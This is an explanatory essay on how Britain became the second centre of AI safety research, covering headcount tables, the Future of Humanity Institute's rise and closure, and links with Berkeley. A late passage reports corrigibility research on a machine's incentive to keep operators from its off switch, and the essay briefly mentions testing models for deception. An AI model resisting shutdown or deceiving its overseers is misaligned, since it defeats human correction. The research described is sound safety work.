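# Why Britain became the second centre of AI safety research

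## In what sense is Britain the second centre of AI safety research?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence can do harm and how to prevent it. Part of the field deals with faults in systems already in use, such as biased decisions or errors on unfamiliar data. Another part deals with the chance that much more capable systems will cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by acting against the intentions of the people who run them. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

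Work on catastrophic risks from AI has two main centres. The larger is the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and many small non-profit groups have grown up around Berkeley. The other, the triangle of Oxford, Cambridge and London, began in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. By November 2023, when the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the triangle had university centres, think tanks, a leading AI company and a new state body for testing AI models. These organisations were close together, and people moved between them. Germany, France and Canada, all strong in AI research, had nothing comparable.

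Britain ranks fourth in AI safety research on the most widely used publication figures. Several competing explanations have been offered for why it became the second centre, and all of them assume that it ranks second.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

The disagreement is mostly about what "AI safety" means. In the broad sense, it covers all research on making AI systems robust, fair, explainable and reliable. In the narrow sense, it covers only research and policy work on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. People who call Britain the second centre mean the narrow sense, and from here on "AI safety" without a qualifier has that meaning.

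The main count of AI safety research in the broad sense comes from the Research Almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. The almanac sorts scientific articles by topic and by the countries of their authors' employers. An article with authors in two countries counts for both.

| Country | AI safety articles (broad sense), 2019–2024 | Of these, highly cited | Highly cited share |
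|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 13% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14% |
| France | 1,159 | outside the top ten | under 9% |

Germany publishes slightly more articles than Britain. Britain moves up to third in highly cited articles, but it is far behind China, and a slightly larger share of Canada's articles are highly cited. No British institution is among the ten most productive organisations, while the Technical University of Munich is, with 340 articles. A reader could not tell from this table alone that AI safety research had settled in Oxford and London.

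Much of the research in the table has little to do with catastrophe. The busiest clusters of articles described in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* concern subjects such as data poisoning (corrupting the examples from which a model learns), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. These are serious subjects, but a computer science department can work on all of them without considering existential risk. The database also leaves out articles that have no English title or abstract, so the Chinese figures are probably too low. The ranking is similar for research on AI governance. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a review of the literature on regulating different types of AI system, places Britain third in number of publications, after the United States and China and ahead of Australia.

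### Counting people instead of articles

No publication database isolates the narrow field, so the best evidence is a list of organisations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is a post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where time and money do the most good. It lists every organisation its author could find, with the founding year and an estimate of the number of full-time jobs at each. One table covers technical groups, which study AI models themselves, and the other covers non-technical groups, which work on policy, governance, strategy or advocacy. The post estimates that the whole field had about 1,100 people in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The two rankings can differ so much because this field is tiny next to the tens of thousands of articles on AI safety in the broad sense.

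The technical rows add up to 604 posts once three closed groups drop out, FHI among them. The non-technical rows add up to 489, slightly below the 500 in the post's text. The list has no column for country. Sorting the rows by head office gives this result:

| Country | Technical posts (604) | Non-technical posts (489) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 352 (58%): every row not named below; the largest are Anthropic 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29 | 155 (32%): every row not named below; the largest are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology 20, AI Objectives Institute 16 |
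| United Kingdom | 143 (24%): AI Security Institute 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo Research 19, David Krueger's group at Cambridge 15, Conjecture 10, London Initiative for Safe AI 10, Geodesic 4, Aligned AI 2, Formation Research 2, ARIA 1 | 146 (30%): Centre for the Governance of AI 40, AI Security Institute 25, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, Ada Lovelace Institute 15, ControlAI 10, Google DeepMind 10, Forethought 8, Center on Long-Term Risk 5, Centre for Long-Term Resilience 5, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk 3 |
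| Remote, spread out or unclear | 74 (12%): Apart Research 30, Timaeus 8, Dovetail 5, EleutherAI 5, Epoch AI 5, PIBBSS 5, Aether 3, Cadenza Labs 3, CaML 3, Contramont 3, Meaning Alignment Institute 3, Orthogonal 1 | 74 (15%): Epoch AI 20, Pause AI 20, The Future Society 18, AI Whistleblower Initiative 5, Rethink Priorities 5, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI 3, AI Standards Labs 2, International AI Governance Alliance 1 |
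| European Union body in Brussels | none | 50 (10%): European AI Office |
| China | 10 (2%): Yaodong Yang's group | 35 (7%): Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence 12, China AI Safety and Development Association 10, Concordia AI 8, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance 5 |
| France | none | 19 (4%): SaferAI 14, CeSIA 5 |
| Canada | 10 (2%): LawZero | none |
| Germany | none | none |
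| Other | 15 (2%): GoodAI and ACS in Czechia 5 each, Lakera in Switzerland 3, CORAL in Israel 2 | 10 (2%): Simon Institute in Switzerland |

On this count Britain has about a quarter of the technical posts and three tenths of the non-technical ones. It has nearly as many non-technical posts as the United States. Germany, France and Canada together have 29 posts, compared with Britain's 289. Even if all the posts in the "unclear" row belonged to a single country, that country would have only about half of Britain's total.

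In the technical table, Britain also has more posts than any American cluster outside the Bay Area. The largest of these, in and around Boston, has 32 posts across two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one at Northeastern University and a Harvard student team. Britain has 143, of which roughly 120 are in London.

Some of these placements are debatable. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a government-backed review of the evidence, supports some of the British ones, as its acknowledgements describe the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Ada Lovelace Institute as UK-based. But DeepMind also employs safety researchers in California, and Krueger has since taken a post in Montreal. If Krueger's group counted as Canadian and half of DeepMind's as American, Britain's technical share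 would fall to 19%. The share could also rise, because MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, has offices in both Berkeley and London, but all 20 of its posts are in the American row. A fair estimate of Britain's technical share is between a fifth and a quarter.

The hub began in Oxford, but now that FHI has closed, only about 10 of the 289 British posts in the list are there. Around 230 are in London, and most of the rest are in Cambridge.

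Britain's share of posts also depends on when the organisations started. Among technical organisations that started before 2023, Britain has 57 of 361 posts, or 16%. Among those that started in 2023 or later, it has 86 of 243, or 35%, and 50 of those 86 are at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In non-technical work, Britain's share is larger among the older organisations, which have 111 posts in Britain and 110 in the entire United States. Its share among the newer ones is 18%. These figures use 2025 headcounts even for older organisations, so they reflect which groups survived and grew rather than the field as it stood in 2022. Still, they suggest that before the Bletchley summit the British hub was strongest in governance, strategy and the study of existential risk, and that many of its technical posts were added at about the time of the summit.

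### How far to trust the list

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the post counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so missed academics who work on the same problems under another label. The researcher also thought that many Chinese groups were absent, and that the figure of 10 for the researcher's own centre should be about 18. The author replied that he had found organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and had estimated headcounts from their websites. For non-technical groups, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

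Some of those guesses overstate Britain's share. A member of the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge institute that studies the ethics and long-term effects of AI, wrote that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed posts concern the risks of transformative AI, and expected something similar at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the posts at each would lower Britain's non-technical share from 30% to about 25%.

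The missing academics matter more for Germany. Its zero in the table cannot be literally true, because in March 2026 the job board *Jobs* advertised a doctoral position in AI safety at the University of Stuttgart and a research assistant post on reasoning models and AI safety at the University of Bonn. Given how evenly matched Germany and Britain are in the broad sense, a careful census of university groups would narrow the gap. To close it, the census would have to find nearly 300 full-time people whom everybody in the field had overlooked, and it would also count British academics.

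Britain clearly ranks ahead of Germany, France and Canada, but its lead over China is less certain. The list includes 45 Chinese posts, but one person searching in English could have missed many. Britain would lose its lead if the true figure were more than six times as high. China's groups also had fewer ties to the two older centres than those centres had to each other.

### Other ways of measuring

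Job adverts offer a way to compare places without estimating headcounts. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of effective altruism, runs a job board with a section for AI safety and policy. According to a comment under *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, from before June 2024, 61 of that section's 112 adverts were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and 35 were elsewhere or remote. London's 14% is lower than its 20% of technical posts on the list, but the ordering is the same. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. It has no full breakdown by country, but of the 386 adverts it counts from governments and other public bodies, 215 came from Britain's AISI.

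Britain's share is higher among training programmes. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected 647 profiles of participants in nine fellowships (short research or placement programmes for people entering the field). Three programmes based in Britain account for 269 of the profiles, or 42%: those of the Centre for the Governance of AI (118), ERA in Cambridge (84) and Pivotal in London (67). MATS accounts for another 218. The profiles include only people who posted their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay does not report where they live now, so the figure does not show how many settled in Britain.

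Sympathetic people are also unevenly spread across countries, but much less so than jobs. *EA Survey 2024*, by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, found that 34.4% of the effective altruists who answered lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 7.0% in Germany and 4.8% in Canada. London was the top city, just ahead of the Bay Area. The survey does not count AI safety staff, but Germany had about half as many respondents as Britain and none of the organisations on the list, so the number of interested people cannot explain the difference on its own.

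All these measures come from people in or near effective altruism, so they may miss laboratories outside it. A laboratory in Munich or Beijing with no link to the movement has little reason to advertise on its job board. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reviews published frameworks that classify the risks of AI, most of them from universities. Of these, 22 had a corresponding author in the United States, 14 in the United Kingdom, 11 in China and 8 in Germany. Britain comes second, though only three documents ahead of China, in a review whose subject is wider than catastrophe and narrower than ETO's. Across the sources, Britain generally ranks higher as the definition of AI safety moves away from fairness and robustness and towards severe risk.

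### The main events, 2005 to 2023

Most of the dates below are founding years from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It dates the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to 2018, but GovAI's work began inside FHI a year earlier. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates the government's taskforce to 24 April 2023. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, that was about six months before the United States announced its own institute.

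| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | FHI opens at the University of Oxford |
| 2009 | Giving What We Can, an early effective altruist organisation, starts in Oxford |
| 2010 | DeepMind, a company that aims to build general AI, starts in London |
| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) starts at Cambridge |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that surpasses humans |
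| 2016 | The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opens at Cambridge |
| 2017 | Work on AI governance begins inside FHI and later becomes GovAI |
| 2018–2019 | The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, both policy organisations, start in London |
| 2021 | GovAI becomes independent of Oxford |
| 2022 | Two safety companies start: Conjecture in London and Aligned AI in Oxford |
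| April 2023 | The government sets up the taskforce that becomes AISI |
| 2023 | Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, starts in London |
| September 2023 | The London Initiative for Safe AI opens a shared office for small groups |
| November 2023 | The Bletchley Park summit |

In this table, the British side of the field consisted for its first five years of one institute and a charity that asked people to give to good causes. Several new organisations appear at once only in the last two years. When the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) announced its shared office, it cited the presence of all the major AI companies, a pool of people who could not or would not move to California, and the government's new interest. These reasons for joining a hub in 2023 may do little to explain what started it in 2005.

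### Five explanations and four kinds of cause

One explanation is that Oxford's moral philosophers made the long-run future a respectable subject, arrived at longtermism (the view that improving that future is a key moral priority), and so began to consider the risks of AI before most computer scientists did. Another is that English let people and ideas move easily between Britain and the circle around Berkeley that was worrying about the same risks. A third is that DeepMind's presence in London gave the field an employer, technical colleagues and a reason to take advanced AI seriously. A fourth is that donors funded the work, above all Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which became FHI's largest funder. The last is that the government was willing to listen, spend money and hire.

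These explanations can all be partly right, because they may describe different kinds of cause. A necessary cause is one without which the hub would not have formed. A sufficient cause would have produced the hub by itself. An amplifier enlarged a hub that was already forming. Path dependence is the lasting effect of early, partly accidental events.

Suppose a street has become famous for its Ethiopian restaurants. The city's permission to run commercial kitchens there was a necessary cause, because no restaurant could have opened without it, but plenty of streets have the same permission and no restaurants. A sufficient cause would have been a developer who built twelve kitchens and filled them all with Ethiopian cooks, but nobody did that. A newspaper article praising the street was an amplifier, because it appeared after the fifth restaurant had opened and seven more followed. The street's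 location is an example of path dependence. The first cook chose it only because a cousin offered a cheap lease, and later cooks came for the suppliers and customers who were already there. If the cousin had owned a shop a mile away, the restaurants would have clustered there instead.

Comparing countries is a good way to test whether a set of conditions was sufficient to produce a hub. If Canada had English, good universities and leading AI scientists and still formed no hub, those conditions were not sufficient. Necessity is harder to test, because it requires judging what would have happened in Britain without a given condition. The answer also depends on whether we are explaining hubs in general or the British one. The Bay Area became the largest hub without Oxford's philosophy department, so that department is not necessary for hubs in general, but it may have been necessary for the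 British one.

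## Did Oxford moral philosophy start the hub?

An Oxford philosopher argued that human extinction would be uniquely bad. People who knew his work founded an institute and several charities in the city, which drew graduates into AI safety. But the people who introduced the subject of AI had been thinking about it before they came to Oxford, which weakens the case that moral philosophy there started the hub.

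### Parfit's argument about extinction

Derek Parfit, who died in 2017, was a philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked readers to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was far greater. Although the first war kills 99 people for every one that the second adds, its survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more, so almost everyone who could ever live has yet to be born, and only the second war would prevent their lives.

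The ranking depends on whether it is a loss when possible people never exist. Many philosophers deny this, because a person who never exists is nobody's victim. Parfit's puzzle, now called the non-identity problem, makes that denial harder to defend. Suppose a government uses up natural resources, and people are poorer in two hundred years as a result. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so those poorer people would not have existed if the government had conserved the resources. If only harm to particular people counts, none of them was wronged. Most of us still think the policy was bad, which suggests that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Someone can accept all this and still deny that adding happy people makes the world better, so the puzzle doesn't settle the question of extinction. Parfit never found a theory of future people that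 satisfied him. The simplest theory, which adds up everyone's happiness, implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that thrives.

Bostrom put numbers on the idea in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He cited a speculative estimate that each century of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least 10^46 potential human lives. He concluded, however, that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space sooner. Suppose that the valuable part of the future would last a billion years, with its value spread evenly. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that value, and cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point would gain 1% of it in expectation. A one-point cut in the risk is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, which is far longer than any delay that anyone could realistically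 cause.

None of this is about AI. Parfit's example was nuclear war, and Bostrom's argument applies equally to an asteroid. Someone who accepts the argument has a reason to look for the threat most likely to end humanity, and to change the subject of their work if another threat comes to seem more likely.

### From argument to institutions to recruits

Part of the connection between Parfit and FHI was that Bostrom and one of his first hires, Anders Sandberg, lodged in Parfit's house, according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a journalist's book about people who work on global risks. Sharing a house is weak evidence of intellectual influence, and Bostrom had published *Astronomical Waste* and an earlier paper on existential risks before FHI opened.

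The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which opened in 2003, gave more tangible help. Sandberg (2024), in his insider's history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that FHI incubated for a long time "inside and alongside" the centre. They shared offices in Littlegate House, and a member of the centre helped to set up and name the institute. The centre's staff took a broad view of practical ethics, in which global policy and future generations counted as much as clinical decisions. This host was valuable because academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI started with none of them. FHI's initial money came from a private benefactor, James Martin.

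Toby Ord connects FHI to effective altruism and is the clearest link back to Parfit, who co-supervised his doctorate. Ord had trained as a computer scientist and was one of Bostrom's early choices for the institute. An argument of Peter Singer's had changed his life: if you would ruin your coat to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you should be willing to spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. In 2009 Ord met William MacAskill, a graduate student with similar ideas, for coffee in a graveyard, and they talked for five hours. They founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. Ord's research gave the movement its method. He found that health programmes in poor countries differed so much in cost-effectiveness that a donor who didn't compare them could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done.

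The same method leads from malaria to AI for anyone who also accepts the argument about the future. If you compare causes by how much an extra person or pound achieves, and extinction would prevent billions of years of human life, then even a small cut in the risk of extinction does more good than almost anything else. In 2010 hardly anyone worked on the risks of AI, so one more person seemed likely to achieve a lot. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford to give careers advice based on this reasoning, naming it after the number of hours in a working life. It told graduates to pick problems that were large, neglected and possible to make progress on, and it eventually ranked the risks of advanced AI first.

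FHI recruited people through its own programmes. In 2018 it started a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. It did so because applicants for ordinary posts had seemed too attached to narrow topics. Its doctoral scholarships went to Oxford students in subjects as varied as law, engineering and zoology, and a summer programme took undergraduates. FHI peaked at about 40 staff just before the pandemic, and Sandberg recalls desks in every conceivable space and research meetings with standing room only.

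Recruitment is the best-supported part of the case, but it came late. Giving What We Can started four years after FHI, and its first concern was global poverty. It is not known how many of the later recruits would have gone into AI safety without the advice. The academic study of longtermism came later still, when the Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 to work on the philosophy and economics of doing the most good. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits its founding director, Hilary Greaves, with building a community of academics around the subject. The institute's history lists a series of Derek Parfit Memorial Lectures and two papers that its staff wrote for a volume on his legacy. Parfit clearly influenced the institute, but when it opened, FHI was 13 years old and had already turned to AI.

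### Where the interest in AI came from

Bostrom's interest in AI and transhumanism developed independently of Oxford philosophy. He studied artificial intelligence, along with philosophy, mathematics and logic, as an undergraduate in Gothenburg. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds and to lengthen human life. Other members included Sandberg; Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology who joined FHI in 2011; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who often corresponded with Bostrom. In a 1997 paper, Bostrom estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

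FHI's early work also fits the transhumanist account. On the first version of its website, in October 2005, FHI promised to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Its first large project, run with the Uehiro Centre from 2006 to 2008 on European Union money, was about the ethics of improving human mental abilities. FHI did some of this work for the funding. Sandberg says that the staff aimed to deliver what the grant required while protecting time for the questions they cared about, and that the lack of unrestricted money scattered their efforts. But he and Bostrom had both chosen human enhancement as a subject long before.

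In these years FHI studied extinction, with AI as one risk among many. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom co-edited a book of the same name that covered asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. In 2009 he began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011, and an early manuscript of the book circulated among the participants. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and the book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Sandberg writes in one place that AI was a major focus from the earliest days and in another that it was not yet a core part of the research when Bostrom began the book. The dates of the conferences and appointments fit the second account better.

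Philosophy partly explains the change. By about 2010, FHI's staff thought that human enhancement still interested academics and the public but would matter much less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Few research groups drop a successful subject for that reason. FHI did because its members had spent years discussing how to choose what to work on, and believed that the most important problem could matter many times more than the next most important one. Ord's comparison of health programmes rests on the same belief.

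Philosophy also shaped the content of the work, although it was mostly not moral philosophy. In a 2012 paper Bostrom defended two claims that became standard in the field. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and surviving. Both claims belong to the theory of rational action. They make an AI catastrophe seem plausible, while the argument from Parfit and Bostrom about the size of the future makes it seem important, and both were needed to justify an institute's attention.

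Later research moved further from academic philosophy. Armstrong worked on how to make a machine indifferent to certain facts about the world, so that it would have no incentive to interfere with them. He and other colleagues studied how to keep a system isolated and how to let people interrupt it safely. Another group surveyed AI researchers about when they expected human-level AI. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to study how governments and companies might manage the technology, and his programme became FHI's largest team. According to Ough, the institute employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg adds that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, so being administered by the philosophy faculty hindered some of the hiring that an AI safety institute most needed.

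### Strong ethics departments without a hub

Good moral philosophy was not enough to start a hub, because Princeton, Rutgers and the Australian National University have comparable reputations in ethics and none of them became a centre of AI safety. Singer, whose argument set Ord on his path, taught at Princeton from 1999 until he retired in 2024. Parfit taught regularly at Rutgers as a visitor. The Australian National University has a long tradition of work on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and one of its philosophers, Alan Hájek, contributed to the Global Priorities Institute's working papers. The 2025 list of organisations has no Australian entry, and its largest American cluster outside the Bay Area is around Boston.

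Rutgers is the most telling case. Nick Beckstead finished a doctoral thesis there in 2013 on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future, which stated longtermism as clearly as anything Oxford had produced by then. He then went to work at FHI. Philosophers could make the argument equally well in New Jersey, but the institute that would pay someone to pursue it was in Oxford.

The comparison shows that an excellent ethics department was not sufficient, but Oxford also had James Martin's money and Bostrom, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Whether such a department was necessary depends on what Bostrom would have done elsewhere. He was interested in AI and had his argument about existential risk before FHI existed, so he might have made the same case from any university that gave him a budget and left him alone. Still, an ethics centre was an unusually natural place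 for such a project. A computer science department would have had less reason to take it in 2005, when few people in the field expected rapid progress.

### The break with the Philosophy Faculty

FHI belonged administratively to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but the two judged work and hired people differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom said the faculty would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired forty years later, appoint someone else to teach it. FHI changed subjects every few years, gave people two- or three-year contracts, and offered to extend about 30% of those contracts.

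Ough writes that FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it. This is hard to believe of staff numbers, since FHI peaked at about 40 staff and Oxford has one of the largest philosophy faculties in the world, but it is more plausible of money and public attention. FHI's 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history, though a large part of it went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to process appointments and later stopped them altogether.

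The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was difficult for the university to host. Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of the same history, that FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg accepts much of this criticism. He says the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.

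FHI staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Routine administration was also laborious. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, who led a successful forecasting project at FHI, was offered a grant to extend it to the whole world. The university found the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

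Attempts to repair the relationship made it worse. FHI asked its biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. In 2021 Dafoe's team left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent GovAI. That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of FHI's relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

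Two scandals followed. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had planned to give heavily to longtermist causes, lost his business empire in late 2022 amid revelations of fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email to the Extropians in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and had spelled out a racial slur. He did so after learning that Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, was about to make it public. The university suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

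A few months later the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Senior staff had considered moving FHI to the Faculty of Physics, attaching it to a college or leaving Oxford, but none of these plans succeeded, partly because they valued the connection with the university. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who had come to collect his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

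The university has never explained the decision in detail. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly reviews the best structures for its research, and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In a second statement, reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* in the student newspaper Cherwell, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the team. In the closing statement on its website, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, pointed out in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* that the faculty had not published its reasons for the freeze. Bostrom says the university cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and, when he asked, denied that the email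 had anything to do with the decision.

Almost all the detail therefore comes from one side. Sandberg worked at FHI from its early days until the end, and the magazine that published Ough's article receives money from Open Philanthropy. Still, both accounts include admissions against FHI's interest, and the dates help to rule out some explanations. Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity*, a hostile piece from an American group, suggests that Bankman-Fried's disgrace may have affected the university's attitude. The disgrace may have affected the last decision, but the freeze began two years before it and more than two years before the email became public.

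Critics also dispute the value of the institute's work. Torres called its ideology "noxious" and "eugenics on steroids". Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of the research was of low quality, and that it was a mistake to separate risks into categories such as AI and biology when the same institutions and incentives produce them all. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought that FHI's picture of one system breaking out and taking over the world was out of date, though he credited Bostrom with backing his fame with serious research. These objections are to FHI's conclusions, but whether it started the hub depends on its impact, and Cremer allows that the research may have had one.

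### Ideas, prestige or shelter

Oxford's moral philosophers gave a reason to treat extinction as a special kind of disaster, and through effective altruism they also helped to supply people, mostly after 2010. FHI was distinctive because it combined their argument about extinction with a concern about AI that came from the transhumanists. That combination was largely Bostrom's work, so Oxford ethics probably did not start the hub. The dates fit much better with the weaker claim that ethics turned a small institute into a movement with recruits.

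Oxford's name also helped. Yudkowsky had worked outside universities, but the chapter he wrote with Bostrom on the ethics of AI appeared in a Cambridge University Press handbook. FHI staff gave evidence in Parliament, and Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. It is hard to say how many of those invitations they would have received without the Oxford affiliation, but the staff's reluctance to leave, even after the freeze, suggests that they valued the name highly.

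Bostrom stressed the shelter that Oxford gave. In a 2018 poem he described it as a magisterially inefficient place with "spaces and hiding places for fragile weeds to bloom", where eccentric people were safe from ridicule. His researchers didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. The British hub probably needed this protection, since nobody else in the country was paying people to study existential risk in 2005. The Uehiro Centre and Martin's donation provided most of the protection, and the faculty played a smaller part.

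The hub did not need Oxford's philosophy faculty for long. By 2025 GovAI had about 40 posts, roughly as many as FHI at its height. Within four months of closing FHI, the university had announced a new laboratory on AI and human flourishing in the Faculty of Philosophy, with none of FHI's staff. The Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025, although it was closer to ordinary academic philosophy and Ough had cited it as proof that such a body could survive within the faculty.

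## What did a common language and ties to Berkeley contribute?

FHI was based in Oxford, but much of the discussion it took part in happened online, in English, among people thousands of miles apart. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had corresponded as members of the Extropians in the 1990s, before either hub existed, so the British and Californian groups grew partly out of the same network.

### A blog from Oxford and a forum in California

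In November 2006 FHI started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how to reason well and what the future might hold. Yudkowsky became one of its main writers, along with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia and a research associate of FHI. Yudkowsky published long series of essays there on probability, common errors of judgement and the difficulty of giving a powerful AI human values. In 2009 he moved the essays to LessWrong, a new forum where any reader could post, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Sandberg calls Overcoming Bias a seed for LessWrong.

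Some readers of these sites, who called themselves rationalists, moved to Berkeley to live near one another and near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded. A 2020 LessWrong post, *The rationalist community's location problem*, puts their number at about 300. So an Oxford institute helped create the Californian community that later supplied it with visitors, co-authors and critics. The institute's help was probably not essential, since Yudkowsky had been writing online for years and could have found another website.

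FHI's staff also used LessWrong, where one of them discussed the institute's finances more frankly than university institutes usually do with strangers. In a comment that Sandberg quotes, this person worried that private donors would see FHI's less relevant, grant-funded work as a reason not to give.

Joint research followed on how to stop a machine from resisting when its operators try to switch it off. A machine that pursues a goal has a reason to keep people away from the off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If the designers simply reward it for being off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. In 2010 Armstrong proposed adding a correction to the machine's score, so that it expects to score equally well whether or not anybody presses the switch, and gains nothing by interfering. In 2015 he, Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers published a paper on this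 problem, which they called corrigibility. They showed that Armstrong's method left a gap, because it gives the machine no reason to keep the switch working.

The Oxford researchers didn't always agree with the Californian ones. In a 2019 report for FHI, Drexler criticised the assumption, common in AI safety research and especially in Yudkowsky's circle, that advanced AI would be an agent with goals. He thought engineers and companies were more likely to build many systems that each performed a limited service, which might provide most of the benefits with fewer risks.

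### Moves in both directions

Visits were the most common form of contact. After Yudkowsky's talk at the 2008 conference, the next notable Californian speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave the keynote at an AI conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013. Three years later Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. FHI's staff attended conferences that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, held in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017. FHI also ran a workshop on malicious uses of AI in 2017. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI in San Francisco and later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the report that followed.

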